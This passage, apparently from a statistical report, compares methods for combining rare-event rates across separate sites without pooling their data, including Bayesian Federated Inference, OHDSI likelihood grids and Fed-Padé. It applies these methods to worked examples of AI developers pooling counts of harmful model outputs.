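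Reweighting can't restore rates missing from the list. After the second round, the kernel, semiparametric and Weierstrass methods had spread ratios between 0.82 and 0.91, possibly because their lists contained too few high rates. In a different test, Nemeth and Sherlock found that a second round can slightly worsen a result when the first under-represents the tail. For a single event rate, the coordinator could avoid this problem by fixing a wide grid of rates in advance, which would also make the first round unnecessary.

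### When the answer lies in the tails

*Parallel MCMC Without Embarrassing Failures* (de Souza, Mesquita and colleagues, 2022) explains why merging posteriors from draws is fragile. A site's draws cluster where its posterior is high and carry little information about other regions. If the sites' posteriors overlap only in their tails, the merged posterior lies where every site has few draws.

The five-developer example has a mild form of this problem. Fewer than 1% of the draws from the developer with four events would fall below the merged mean of 6.0 per 100,000. If that developer sent 100 draws, the coordinator would probably receive one or none in the region that matters most.

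If that developer had seen 40 events instead, the merged mean would be 42 per 100,000. Almost none of its draws would fall below that, and only about 1 in 4,400 draws from a zero-event developer would exceed it, so any method based on draws would have to extrapolate. Such a gap between developers would also be strong evidence against the common-rate model.

Gaussian processes also have to extrapolate beyond the furthest draw, where Nemeth and Sherlock's fitted curve returns to a quadratic, the log of a bell curve. For a rare event, the true log posterior falls in nearly a straight line at high rates. The quadratic eventually falls faster, which can make high rates look less likely than they are.

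De Souza and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 observations with three possible outcomes, two of which each had a probability of 1 in 1,000. They divided the data into ten parts, so most parts would contain no rare outcome. Their error score is the average share of the true and estimated curves that does not overlap, and they consider anything below 0.2 reasonable.

| Method | First merge | After a second round |
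|---|---|---|
| Semiparametric product | 0.49 | – |
| Kernel density product | 0.43 | – |
| Product of bell curves | 0.26 | – |
| Gaussian process | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| Parallel active inference | 0.028 | 0.009 |

In parallel active inference, their own method, the sites exchange some of the parameter values they have drawn, and each calculates its log posterior at the others' values. Each site then adds points where its fitted curve is uncertain and the posterior could be high. This reduces the tail problem before merging, although after a second round the ordinary Gaussian process did almost as well.

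The second round does not fix every bad merge. On a posterior with four separate peaks, it only reduced the Gaussian process's error from 0.93 to 0.87, because the first merge had missed whole peaks. Parallel active inference had an error of 0.037. The posterior for a single event rate normally has one peak, so a missing tail is the more relevant danger for AI developers.

### Newer methods

Pagani and colleagues (2026) tested a case close to the rare-event problem. They modelled hard-drive failures with the data divided into 16 parts, and one family of drives had only 17 failures, about one per part. Consensus averaging had an error of 0.40 to 0.43 on a similar overlap score, and more draws did not reduce it. Their own method, Approximate Bayesian Fusion, reached an error of 0.03 in about a minute. It takes one draw from each site, moves the draws gradually towards a common value along random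 paths, and weights each path using the local posteriors.

The model was deliberately difficult, so the gap will often be smaller. On data from New York flights, consensus averaging had an error of about 0.07, against about 0.025 for fusion at its more accurate settings. One airline had no flights in 41 of the 64 parts, but this did little harm because those parts, unlike zero-event tests, have wide posteriors for the airline's effect and so get little weight.

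Fusion would be awkward for AI developers, though, because the coordinator needs the slope and curvature of every local log posterior at many new points as the paths develop. Each developer would have to answer repeated queries or hand over its log posterior as a function.

Carlotti and colleagues' Product Monte Carlo method needs only draws from the local posteriors. It repeatedly takes one draw from each site, then regresses the average of each set of draws on how much they differ. The prediction at zero difference estimates the merged mean. The same approach can estimate the probability that the rate exceeds a limit. The reported uncertainty grows when the local posteriors barely overlap, so the coordinator can see that the merge is unreliable. In a test that treated two clinics' trial data as private, the estimate was close to the merged mean. This was a fairly easy case because draws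 from two sites are close together far more often than draws from many.

Medical researchers have also compared a second round of communication with a more detailed first summary. Montagnani, Coolen and Jonker (2026), in *An Accurate and Privacy-Preserving Single-Communication Federated Inference Algorithm*, simulated deaths among 371 trauma patients in three hospitals. Their simplest method, which approximated each hospital's log-likelihood with a quadratic, had a mean squared error of 0.0125 relative to the merged estimate. Adding a term for skewness reduced the error to 0.0034. Keeping the quadratic and adding a second round, in which every hospital reported the slope and curvature of its log-likelihood at the first combined estimate, reduced it to 0.0002.

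With the patients divided among 12 small centres, the errors were 0.2285, 0.1592 and 0.0328. The skewness term also occasionally produced estimates far from the merged estimate. About 30% of the patients in the original data died, so the events were much more common than those AI developers face. The results still suggest that a second exchange helps more than a more elaborate first summary.

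## Bayesian Federated Inference: sending an estimate and its curvature

Hospitals that treat rare cancers have much the same problem as AI developers. Each sees too few patients for a reliable analysis, and privacy law prevents them from pooling their records. Jonker and colleagues designed Bayesian Federated Inference for these hospitals. Each hospital analyses its own data once, then sends the coordinator the peak of its log posterior and the curvature there, which measures how sharply the log posterior bends. The coordinator uses these to estimate what an analysis of the merged data would have found.

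Bayesian Federated Inference needs only one round of communication, which matters because every round takes up hospital staff's time. Pazira, Massa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Federated Inference for Survival Models* that ordinary federated learning can easily take more than 100 rounds, because it passes estimates back and forth until they settle. The coordinator can also add a late hospital's results without asking the others to repeat anything.

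### The derivation

Write β for the unknown quantity, such as the logarithm of the event rate, and suppose there are L centres.

1. Centre i finds the peak bᵢ of its log posterior. It also calculates Aᵢ, which is minus the second derivative at the peak. A sharper peak has a larger Aᵢ, and 1/√Aᵢ is roughly the posterior's standard deviation.
2. The slope at a peak is zero, so the simplest curve that matches the log posterior there is a quadratic with no linear term:

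   log p(β | Dᵢ) ≈ constant − ½Aᵢ(β − bᵢ)²

   This is the logarithm of a bell curve, so the step is a normal approximation.
3. Every prior is normal with mean zero. Its precision (one divided by its variance) is Pᵢ at centre i and P in the merged analysis, so its logarithm is −½Pᵢβ² or −½Pβ², plus a constant.
4. The coordinator multiplies the posteriors and corrects for the priors, which on the log scale means adding and subtracting. The result is another quadratic:

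   −½[A₁(β − b₁)² + … + A_L(β − b_L)²] − ½(P − P₁ − … − P_L)β²

Its curvature A and peak b are

A = A₁ + … + A_L + P − (P₁ + … + P_L)

b = (A₁b₁ + … + A_L b_L) ÷ A

With several parameters, each b becomes a list of numbers and each A a matrix, but the formulas keep the same form. The only approximation is in step 2. It improves as data accumulate, and Jonker, Pazira and Coolen (2024) prove in *Bayesian Federated Inference for regression models based on non-shared multicenter data sets* that the method loses no information in very large samples. Experiments are needed to determine how well it works with small samples.

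### How close it came in hospital data

Jonker and colleagues tested the method on the 371 trauma patients described earlier. The three groups of hospitals had 49, 106 and 216 patients, of whom 43%, 40% and 22% died. A logistic regression predicted death from age, sex, injury severity and level of consciousness.

For a patient with average characteristics, the merged analysis implies a 15% risk of death and the federated estimate implies 18%. The coefficient for consciousness was −1.98 in the merged analysis and −1.74 in the federated one. Jonker and colleagues call the estimates very similar, but that seems generous because both gaps are close to one posterior standard deviation.

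Some of the gap came from real differences between the hospitals. When Jonker and colleagues reassigned the patients at random 1,000 times, the typical gap for consciousness fell to 0.14. When they then spread the same patients over nine groups of 40 or 51, with about a dozen deaths in each, the gap rose to 0.38. Lowering the prior precision from 0.1 to 0.01 raised it to 0.56, more than twice the posterior standard deviation. A stronger prior brought the two analyses closer together, but Jonker and colleagues warn that this does not make either more accurate, because it pulls both towards zero.

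The predicted risks of death typically differed by 1.3 percentage points with three randomly formed groups and the 0.1 prior. That error is small for trauma patients, but it equals 1,300 per 100,000, which is over 200 times the merged rate in the five-developer example.

In the later paper, Jonker and colleagues simulated four centres of various sizes and compared the method with an average of the local estimates weighted by sample size.

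| Patients at the four centres | Federated estimate: distance from merged | Weighted average: distance from merged | Federated estimate: distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50, 50 | 0.38 | 2.23 | 0.46 |
| 50, 50, 100, 100 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 100, 100, 200, 200 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 200, 200, 400, 400 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

*Typical (root-mean-square) distances for the intercept, whose true value was 1, under the weakest prior.*

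The curvature clearly helps in small samples. In the largest samples, the error added by keeping the data apart is small compared with the ordinary uncertainty from limited data. However, the simulation settings imply that about 44% of the simulated patients had the event.

None of these tests had events nearly as rare as those that concern AI developers. Even in the academic hospitals, where trauma deaths were least common, almost 50 of the 216 patients died. Pazira and colleagues extended the method to survival times, partly to study salivary gland cancer, and report results very similar to those from merged data. That cancer is rare, so there are few patients to study, but death among those patients need not be rare.

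### What zero events do to the peak

On the log scale, the log-likelihood of x events in n runs is approximately

xβ − n e^β

where β is the logarithm of the event rate. For a zero-event developer, only −n e^β remains. This is almost flat at low rates and falls steeply at high ones. With 20,000 clean runs, it barely distinguishes a rate of one in ten million from one in a hundred million, but it is already 3 units down at 15 per 100,000. It has no peak, because it keeps rising slightly as the rate falls towards zero.

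Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used when a local posterior has no unique maximum, and suggest changing the prior. A normal prior creates a peak where its upward pull balances the downward push of the clean runs, so the peak's location depends heavily on the prior.

Their logistic regressions use priors centred on zero log-odds, or an event rate of 50%. Under the three prior precisions from their trauma simulations, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a developer with 20,000 runs without an event would report a posterior peak at about 39, 5.0 and 0.6 events per 100,000 runs respectively, from the same data.

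Using the event rate instead of its logarithm would not help. Under a uniform prior, the posterior would peak at a rate of zero, where its slope is not zero, so step 2 of the derivation would fail.

### Five developers on the log scale

Suppose the five developers agree on a normal prior for the log rate with mean −9 and standard deviation 2. This prior is centred on a rate of about 12 per 100,000 and gives 95% probability to rates between about 0.2 and 620 per 100,000. The formulas require a prior mean of zero, so let β be the log rate plus 9, which has prior mean 0 and prior precision 1/4.

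Each developer's peak is where

x − nθ − β/4 = 0

and the curvature there is nθ + 1/4. Here θ is the event rate at the peak, so nθ is the number of events expected at that rate.

| | Peak β | Peak rate per 100,000 | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events (each of three) | −1.737 | 2.2 | 0.684 |
| One event | −0.735 | 5.9 | 1.434 |
| Four events | 0.454 | 19.4 | 4.136 |
| Combined by the formulas | −0.414 | 8.2 | 6.62 |
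| Merged analysis | −0.861 | 5.2 | 5.47 |

The combined curvature is 3 × 0.684 + 1.434 + 4.136 − 4 × 0.25 = 6.62, because the five local priors include four surplus copies. The weighted sum of the peaks is −2.74, and dividing by 6.62 gives −0.414, or 8.2 per 100,000. The peak of the merged posterior is at 5.2. (This differs from the earlier target of 6.0 because the prior is different and because 6.0 was a mean, not a peak.)

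The method therefore overestimates the rate by about 56% and makes the estimate look too precise. Its 95% interval runs from 3.8 to 17.5 per 100,000, while a bell curve fitted at the merged peak gives 2.3 to 12.1.

Every developer's quadratic pushes the estimate too far upwards, whatever that developer's count. The slope of the log posterior is x − nθ − β/4, and because nθ grows exponentially with β, a graph of the slope against β bends downwards. The quadratic replaces this curve with a straight line that touches it at the developer's own peak and lies above it everywhere else.

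At the merged peak, the exact log posterior of the developer with four events has a slope of 3.17, but its quadratic has a slope of 5.44. Four events can provide only limited evidence against low rates, while the quadratic keeps getting steeper as the rate falls. This gap accounts for about three-quarters of the error. Nearly all the rest comes from the three zero-event developers, whose quadratics each have a slope of −0.60 instead of the exact −0.83, and so understate how much their clean runs should lower the estimate.

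An overestimate is at least on the cautious side, but it grows as the prior becomes vaguer.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Peak with no events | Combined by the formulas | Merged analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Approaching a flat prior | Towards zero | 15.2 | 5.0 |

*Peak rates per 100,000 runs. All the priors are centred on a log rate of −9.*

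A vague prior is the worst choice here, though an analyst who wanted to be neutral would probably choose one. As the prior flattens, the curvature at each zero-event developer's peak shrinks towards zero, and 60,000 clean runs stop affecting the result. The 15.2 comes from averaging only the other two developers' log rates, with weights of 1 and 4. In consensus Monte Carlo, inverse-variance weights on the plain rate had the opposite fault and let the zero-event developers dominate.

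The coordinator receives enough information to avoid the error. Subtracting 0.25 from a zero-event developer's curvature gives nθ = 0.434, and dividing by the peak rate gives n = 20,000. Putting these values into the equation for the peak gives x = 0. The coordinator can recover every developer's counts this way, as it can from a Beta posterior, and could then rebuild the exact likelihoods and obtain 5.2. For simple counts, the quadratic therefore adds error without keeping the counts hidden.

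### Letting some parameters differ

All of this assumes the common-rate model. Jonker and colleagues extended the method to centres that differ, for instance in their average outcome or the effect of one covariate (a recorded characteristic such as age). The local analyses stay the same, because the coordinator decides afterwards which parameters the centres share and can try several choices on the same summaries.

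Take a regression with one shared coefficient and a separate intercept for each centre. Centre i's curvature matrix has an entry Sᵢ for the shared coefficient, Cᵢ for the intercept and Kᵢ linking the two. If the intercept priors are the same in the local and merged analyses, the coordinator uses the weight

Wᵢ = Sᵢ − Kᵢ²/Cᵢ

for centre i's estimate of the shared coefficient. The subtraction removes the information that the centre used up in estimating its own intercept. The coordinator multiplies each local estimate by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights, adjusted for surplus priors as before. If the combined coefficient differs from centre i's own by some amount, its intercept moves by Kᵢ/Cᵢ times that amount in the opposite direction.

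The estimate of a centre's own intercept can therefore improve even though no other centre shares that intercept. In simulations of four centres with 50, 50, 100 and 100 patients, the first centre's intercept was typically 2.65 away from the merged estimate when the centre used only its own data. The federated method reduced this difference to 0.27.

Ignoring real differences can also make the method's results differ from those of the merged analysis. Jonker and colleagues used simulated data on stress among 1,000 nurses in 25 hospitals, where average stress varied between hospitals. With one common intercept, the federated estimate of the unexplained variance was 0.54, against 0.91 in the merged analysis. The merged analysis counted differences between hospitals as unexplained variation, but no single hospital's data contained those differences. With an intercept for each hospital, the federated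 estimate was 0.58 and the merged estimate was 0.61.

They also suggest comparing each centre's estimate with the combined estimate from the others. In the five-developer example, the developer with four events has a peak rate about 8.5 times that of the other four combined. The 95% interval for this ratio is about 1.9 to 39, so the check would cast doubt on the common-rate model, as the earlier exact calculation did.

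However, the extension offers little help with a bare event rate. The intercept is then the only parameter, so if each developer has its own, they share nothing and each gets back its local result. Jonker and colleagues also caution that adding many centre-specific parameters defeats the purpose of pooling. A hierarchical model would avoid this, but it needs random centre effects, which the method's software does not include.

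### Where the method works well

With more events, the quadratic approximation soon becomes adequate. Suppose the five developers had 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 events in 20,000 runs each. Under a nearly flat prior, the formulas would give about 52 events per 100,000 runs, compared with 50 for the merged analysis. With 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 events, they would give 252.5 compared with 250. That 1% error is small compared with the merged estimate's standard error of about 6%. The method could therefore suit milder and more common misbehaviour, such as flattery.

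Its main advantage over sending counts comes when covariates matter. Developers might want to know how the failure rate depends on conversation length, language and tool access. Counts for every combination of these would soon become almost as detailed as the original data. With a five-parameter regression, each developer sends only five estimates and the 15 distinct entries of a curvature matrix. But rare events can still cause problems in a regression, because a developer may have plenty of events overall and none in one category.

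*BFI* (Pazira, 2026) describes free software for the method in the statistical language R. Each centre runs one function to fit its model, and the coordinator runs another to combine the results. Centres must first agree on how to define and code every variable. The software handles linear, logistic and survival models, but not Poisson regression, a standard choice for modelling counts.

One demonstration used 2,982 breast cancer patients, divided at random into three equal groups. The analysis took two rounds because the centres first had to model which patients received chemotherapy. The federated estimate of chemotherapy's effect was −0.1984, and a merged analysis using the same treatment model gave −0.1992. The software's standard deviation of 0.037 was less trustworthy, since a more robust calculation on the merged data gave 0.090. The merged analysis has the same fault if it uses the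 software's simpler formula, so agreement between the federated and merged results does not show that the uncertainty is right.

Pazira also notes that keeping individual records at each centre does not formally guarantee privacy. The five-developer example shows this, since its counts can be recovered.

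## Drug-safety networks: sending the shape of the likelihood

In late 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted reports linking the epilepsy drug levetiracetam to angioedema, a rapid swelling of the face, tongue and throat that can be fatal. The side effect is too rare for one hospital or insurer to study alone. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) is a research network whose members run shared analysis code on their own patient records instead of pooling the records. The network searched ten databases covering over 300 million patients. About 350,000 of them had started either levetiracetam or an older drug, phenytoin.

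*Risk of angioedema associated with levetiracetam compared with phenytoin* (Duke, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) compared about 134,000 of these patients, matched on their medical histories. Angioedema occurred in 54 patients taking levetiracetam and 71 taking phenytoin. Three databases had no cases and a fourth had only one, so none of the four could produce an estimate. The other six gave a combined *hazard ratio* of 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.31. This shows no sign of extra risk from levetiracetam, though the interval allows an increase of up to 31%.

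A quadratic summary works only if the likelihood has a peak, and the likelihood from a drug-safety database with no events often has none. OHDSI's researchers now send the shape of the likelihood instead, which also removes the need for a prior adjustment, because a likelihood contains no prior. A coordinator that wants a posterior combines the likelihoods and then multiplies the result by its chosen prior once. AI developers would have the same mixture of small counts and zeros as these databases.

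### Why a ratio is harder than a rate

The *hazard* is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it. A hazard ratio divides one group's hazard by another's, so a ratio of 2 means the event is twice as likely in the first group at any moment. Researchers usually estimate the ratio with *Cox regression*, which assumes that the ratio stays constant over time. At each event, the method compares the affected person with everyone else then under observation, so the underlying rate cancels out and only the ratio remains.

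AI developers face a similar comparison whenever a new model replaces an old one. Ratios are useful for pooling because developers use different graders. If one developer's grader misses half the events from both the old and new models, both measured rates halve but their ratio stays the same.

However, a ratio depends on two small counts instead of one. Suppose each of the five developers had also tested its previous model in 20,000 runs, with 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4 events. Write R for the new model's event rate divided by the old one's. Any given event then came from the new model with probability R/(1 + R), so x events from the new model and y from the old give the likelihood

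Rˣ ÷ (1 + R)ˣ⁺ʸ

If a developer has events from both models, its likelihood peaks at x/y. The second developer had no events from the new model and two from the old, so its likelihood is 1/(1 + R)², which keeps rising as R falls towards zero. The first developer saw no events from either model, so its likelihood is flat. Its 40,000 runs contain no information about the ratio, although they are good evidence that both rates are low.

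Drug researchers also have to account for doctors choosing who gets which drug. OHDSI's studies estimate each patient's probability of receiving one drug rather than the other (the *propensity score*) and compare patients with similar scores. The hazard ratio comes from that adjusted comparison, so the sites can't just send counts of patients and events. An AI developer can avoid most of this adjustment by running the same prompts on both models, but would need some to compare models on live traffic, since users bring different tasks to different models.

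Duke and colleagues checked their adjustment with 100 *negative controls*, which are outcomes that neither drug should affect. A biased comparison would have produced ratios far from 1 for these outcomes, and the team found little bias. A developer could run the same check with behaviours that it has good reason to think did not change between models.

A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the comparison group is safe. In its own analysis, the FDA found that angioedema was about as common with levetiracetam as with other epilepsy drugs that already carried a warning. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Keppra (levetiracetam)*, the FDA therefore added the risk to levetiracetam's label in April 2017. Similarly, a new AI model could match its predecessor's failure rate exactly and still fail too often.

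### Four ways to describe a likelihood

*Combining Cox Regressions Across a Heterogeneous Distributed Research Network* (Schuemie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared four summaries that a site could send. Each describes the likelihood of β, the logarithm of the hazard ratio.

- The *normal* summary is the peak μ and the width σ of a bell curve. If one group has no events, there is no peak and the site has nothing to send.
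- The *skew-normal* summary adds a third number, α, which tilts the bell curve to one side.
- The *custom* summary also has three numbers, but its formula imitates the likelihood of a Cox regression.
- The *grid* is a list of the log-likelihood at 1,000 values of β, evenly spaced between hazard ratios of 0.1 and 10. Each ratio on the list is about 0.5% higher than the one before.

The custom formula is

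log f(β) = −[(β − μ)² ÷ 2σ²] × e^(γ(β − μ))

With γ = 0, the formula gives an ordinary bell curve. A positive γ makes the curve fall steeply on the right and gently on the left, much like −n e^β, the log-likelihood of a developer with no events. The site fits the formula's parameters to its true log-likelihood, giving most weight to values of β where the likelihood is high.

In one of the databases, the liver-injury counts for two antidepressants included a zero, and the likelihood had no peak. The fitted custom summary was μ = −3.72, σ = 8.39 and γ = 0.47. With these values, the formula gives a curve that is 57% of its maximum height at a hazard ratio of 1 and about 1% at a ratio of 10. The database therefore provides good evidence against a tenfold risk, and the normal summary would have discarded that evidence.

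If all sites share one true ratio, the coordinator multiplies their likelihoods by adding their log-likelihoods at each of the 1,000 grid points. The point with the highest total is the estimate, and the 95% interval contains every point whose total is within 1.92 of the highest.

The same procedure works for a single event rate, but the grid has to be wider because rates of harm can differ by factors of thousands. A grid of 1,000 points from 0.1 to 1,000 per 100,000 would put neighbouring rates about 0.9% apart. In the five-developer example, the summed curve would peak at 5.0 per 100,000 with an interval from 1.8 to 10.7, exactly as the merged data would. Combining it with a uniform prior gives the merged posterior found earlier. Stopping the grid at 0.1 per 100,000 loses little, because a zero-event developer's likelihood there is already 98% of its maximum.

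### How much the normal summary loses

Schuemie and Chen (2025), in *EvidenceSynthesis*, give a real example of how the shapes differ, with 3 events among 22,002 patients on one drug and 25 among 130,200 on the other. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.02. Both limits of the bell curve's 95% interval were too high, at 0.27 and 3.78, compared with 0.22 and 3.31 from the true likelihood.

In another of their comparisons, none of the 2,834 patients on one drug had the event, compared with 10 of the 15,168 on the other. If we ignore the adjustment for medical history and any difference in follow-up, the likelihood is about 18% of its maximum at equal risk and about 1% of its maximum at triple the risk on the first drug, and a normal summary can't express either fact.

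Schuemie and colleagues measured the damage in simulations. They varied the size of the effect, the number and size of the sites, the share of patients on the new drug and the number of propensity-score groups. This gave 540 scenarios in which every site had the same true ratio and 216 random-effects scenarios, in which the ratio could vary between sites. They ran each scenario 1,000 times.

The share of patients on the new drug mattered most. As the two groups became more unequal in size, the normal summary became more biased and its 95% intervals contained the true ratio less often. The other three summaries were essentially unbiased throughout.

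Unequal groups can cause bias. Suppose 10% of a site's patients take the new drug, the two drugs are equally risky, and the site records ten events. There is a 35% chance that none of the events occur on the new drug, and almost no chance that all of them do. Dropping sites without a peak therefore removes only sites where the new drug looked safe. The remaining sites average 1.5 events on the new drug instead of 1. AI comparisons could easily be this unequal, because a deployed model has far more recorded runs than an unreleased one.

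In the random-effects scenarios, the normal summary's coverage was already low and fell further as the number of sites rose. Adding sites narrows the interval but doesn't correct an error that all the sites share, so the interval tightens around the wrong value. Schuemie and colleagues were most concerned about networks of more than ten sites. There are fewer leading AI developers than that, but a coordinator that pooled many separate tests from each developer could still reach that number.

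The grid was the most accurate. Its average bias was 0.000 on the log scale in both sets of simulations, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95.2% of the time in the first set and 94.8% in the second. The custom summary's bias was 0.013 in the first set, or about 1.3% of the ratio. But the grid failed to give an estimate in 1.5% of runs in the first set, compared with 0.8% for the custom summary, probably because the peak sometimes lay outside the range from 0.1 to 10.

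### Three antidepressant comparisons

Schuemie and colleagues also had direct access to four American insurance databases, so they could analyze the merged data and compare the result with that from each summary. They picked three comparisons with small or zero counts from an earlier study of 17 depression treatments and 22 outcomes.

| Comparison | Merged analysis | Normal | Skew-normal | Custom | Grid |
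|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amitriptyline vs citalopram, liver injury | 1.59 (0.91–2.70) | 1.77 (1.01–3.11) | 1.59 (0.88–2.72) | 1.60 (0.90–2.72) | 1.59 (0.91–2.69) |
| Nortriptyline vs duloxetine, liver injury | 0.84 (0.28–2.06) | 0.81 (0.25–2.60) | 0.83 (0.28–2.01) | 0.83 (0.28–2.05) | 0.84 (0.28–2.05) |
| Nortriptyline vs venlafaxine, decreased libido | 0.76 (0.55–1.03) | 0.83 (0.61–1.14) | 0.77 (0.55–1.03) | 0.76 (0.55–1.03) | 0.76 (0.56–1.02) |

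*Hazard ratios with 95% intervals, assuming one true ratio for all four databases.*

In the first comparison, the normal summary's interval excludes 1, so a regulator would have seen a statistically significant risk of liver injury from amitriptyline, but the merged data show no significant risk. All four databases had events in both groups here, so the false result came entirely from the shape of the normal curve.

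Two databases dropped out of each of the other comparisons because they had zero counts. In the third comparison, neither database had any cases among the nortriptyline patients, and excluding the two databases raised the ratio from 0.76 to 0.83. The grid reproduced the merged estimate to two decimal places in all three comparisons.

The normal summary was off by no more than about 11%, even though these cases were chosen for their skewed likelihoods. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the problem was milder here than in the simulations, but this does little to reassure them because four databases is a small network. Any of the three better summaries would be good enough for most purposes. For a single event rate, the grid seems the obvious choice, since 1,000 numbers are easy to send and nobody has to check whether a formula fits.

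### What dropping zero-event sites costs

Leaving out sites without events is common practice. Four of the ten angioedema databases produced no ratio. A fifth database had an estimated ratio of exactly zero, which an ordinary meta-analysis also can't use, because zero has no logarithm.

Dropping zero-event sites distorts an estimate of a single rate much more than an estimate of a ratio. In the five-developer example, dropping the three zero-event developers discards 60,000 clean runs, which were most of the evidence that the harm is rare. That leaves 5 events in 40,000 runs, so the raw rate rises from 5 to 12.5 per 100,000.

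The rule itself causes this error. Any developer that remains has at least one event in 20,000 runs, so the combined rate can never be below 5 per 100,000, however safe the models are. If the true rate were 1 per 100,000, the remaining developers would average about 5.5 per 100,000. If none of the five tests produced an event, no developers would remain and the coordinator would have no estimate, despite 100,000 runs without a failure.

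For a ratio, it depends on which counts are zero. In the invented comparison, the new models had 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 events, and the old models had 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4.

| | Ratio of new to old | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All five likelihoods multiplied (same as merged) | 0.50 | 0.16 to 1.41 |
| Normal summaries, last two developers only | 0.74 | 0.23 to 2.42 |

Dropping the first developer loses no information about the ratio, because its likelihood is flat. The second and third developers had three events from their old models and none from their new ones, which is evidence of improvement. Without them, the new models look only about a quarter safer than the old ones instead of twice as safe.

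The one good reason to exclude a site with no events is that it may be unable to record them. *Enabling the analysis of patient-level data across jurisdictions for research use* (Harmon, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied kidney disease among Canadian patients with diabetes and left out Quebec because it had no recorded cases. Between 13% and 19% of patients in the other regions had the disease, so unless Quebec contributed very few patients, its zero probably reflects missing records.

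An AI developer that reports zero events could likewise have a grader that doesn't detect the harm. The coordinator could ask each developer to plant some known failures among its transcripts and report how many the grader detects. It would then exclude developers that fail this check and keep those that pass, even if they report zero events.

### Fewer points, more parameters

OHDSI has since shortened the grid. Schuemie and Chen describe the best practice in 2025 as an *adaptive grid*, which puts more points where the likelihood bends sharply. The current software guide, OHDSI's *Effect estimate synthesis using non-normal likelihood approximations*, also describes a *grid with gradients*, in which each site sends the log-likelihood and its slope at eight fixed points, plus the peak if there is one. The coordinator joins the points with smooth curves that match their heights and slopes.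 This method is now the default, according to the software manual, CRAN's *Package {EvidenceSynthesis}*.

Using slopes as well as heights greatly reduces the number of points needed. With OHDSI's eight-point spacing, each ratio is 1.93 times the one before. If the five developers used that spacing for event rates, two neighbouring points might be 5 and 9.7 per 100,000. Halfway between them on the log scale, a straight line through the two heights would put the merged log-likelihood 0.38 too low. Using the slopes as well reduces the error to about 0.003.

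The guide's example uses five simulated sites with a typical true ratio of 2. The first site alone gives an estimate of 0.80, with an interval from 0.30 to 2.52, so its estimate is on the wrong side of 1. Combining the five curves gives an estimate of 2.02, with an interval from 1.09 to 4.20.

Grids work much less well with several unknown quantities. Harmon and colleagues tried a four-dimensional grid, covering an intercept and the effects of high blood pressure, sex and age on kidney disease in five Canadian regions. With steps of 0.005, each region had to calculate the log-likelihood at about 61 million combinations, which took roughly six and a half hours, compared with 0.4 seconds for the ordinary meta-analysis.

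The grid's estimate for high blood pressure was 1.34% away from the merged estimate, against 4.09% for the meta-analysis. Harmon and colleagues call this a strong performance, but the meta-analysis was closer for the intercept and for age, and the two methods were about equally close for sex. The grid's step of 0.005 was more than three times the standard error of the merged estimate for age, which was 0.0014. This was too coarse to describe the likelihood, and the grid's interval for age collapsed to a single value. Kidney disease was also common in these data, so the ordinary meta-analysis worked fairly well.

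OHDSI avoids the problem by having each site adjust for everything else locally and send a curve for only one quantity. An AI developer could do the same by using a complicated model of its own prompts and graders, then sending the coordinator a one-dimensional curve for the event rate.

### Sending derivatives

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Padé approximant meets federated learning*, objected that sending full grids takes too much communication and proposed Fed-Padé, which summarizes each site's data in five numbers. Each site calculates its log-likelihood and the first four derivatives at an agreed starting value. The coordinator adds each number across sites and uses the totals to rebuild the combined curve. A site with no events can take part because its own log-likelihood doesn't need a peak.

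A Taylor polynomial could also use these five numbers, but polynomials soon go wrong away from the starting value. Fed-Padé uses a *Padé approximant*, which is one polynomial divided by another. Writing t for the distance from the starting value, it is

(a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²) ÷ (1 + b₁t + b₂t²)

The formula has five unknown coefficients, which the coordinator chooses so that the curve has the right height and first four derivatives at t = 0.

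Suppose the five developers agree to start from a rate of 10 events per 100,000 runs, twice the raw merged rate. Each would expect two events at that rate, and the derivatives with respect to the log rate are simple.

| Developer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No events (each of three) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| One event | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Four events | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
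| Sum over all five | −5 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The approximant built from these sums peaks at 5.00 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.7. The peak and the interval both match the merged analysis. The method also works well with a poor starting value.

| Starting rate | Quadratic (two derivatives) | Fourth-degree polynomial | Fed-Padé |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
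| 50 | 20.3 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

*Location of the peak, per 100,000 runs. The merged analysis gives 5.0.*

The last two columns use the same information, so the improvement comes only from dividing one polynomial by another instead of using a single polynomial. However, the denominator can reach zero, which would send the curve to infinity. That does not happen in this example, but a coordinator should plot the curve before trusting it.

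In simulations from *Padé approximant meets federated learning*, Fed-Padé's median relative bias against the merged analysis was below 0.1%, while ordinary meta-analysis was off by up to 50%. The meta-analysis was also unstable in up to 75% of runs in some scenarios. The 0.1% is a median and the 50% is a worst case, so they are not directly comparable, and Fed-Padé could still have failed badly in some runs. On the same three antidepressant comparisons that Schuemie and colleagues used, Fed-Padé was within 1% of the merged estimate each time, and meta-analysis was off by around 10%.

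For a single event rate, Fed-Padé has no clear advantage over a grid. Sending 1,000 numbers takes almost no bandwidth, and a grid needs no starting value. The derivatives would matter more if each evaluation of the likelihood were slow.

### Borrowing one site's curve

*One-shot distributed regression* needs even less from most of the sites. One of them, the lead site, uses its own records to draw its full log-likelihood. The others send only the slope and curvature of theirs at an agreed starting value β̄. Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Interpretable Regression Analysis for Binary Data*, explain how the lead site combines them into a *surrogate likelihood*. For one unknown quantity, it is

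ℓ₁(β) + (g − g₁)β + ½(h − h₁)(β − β̄)²

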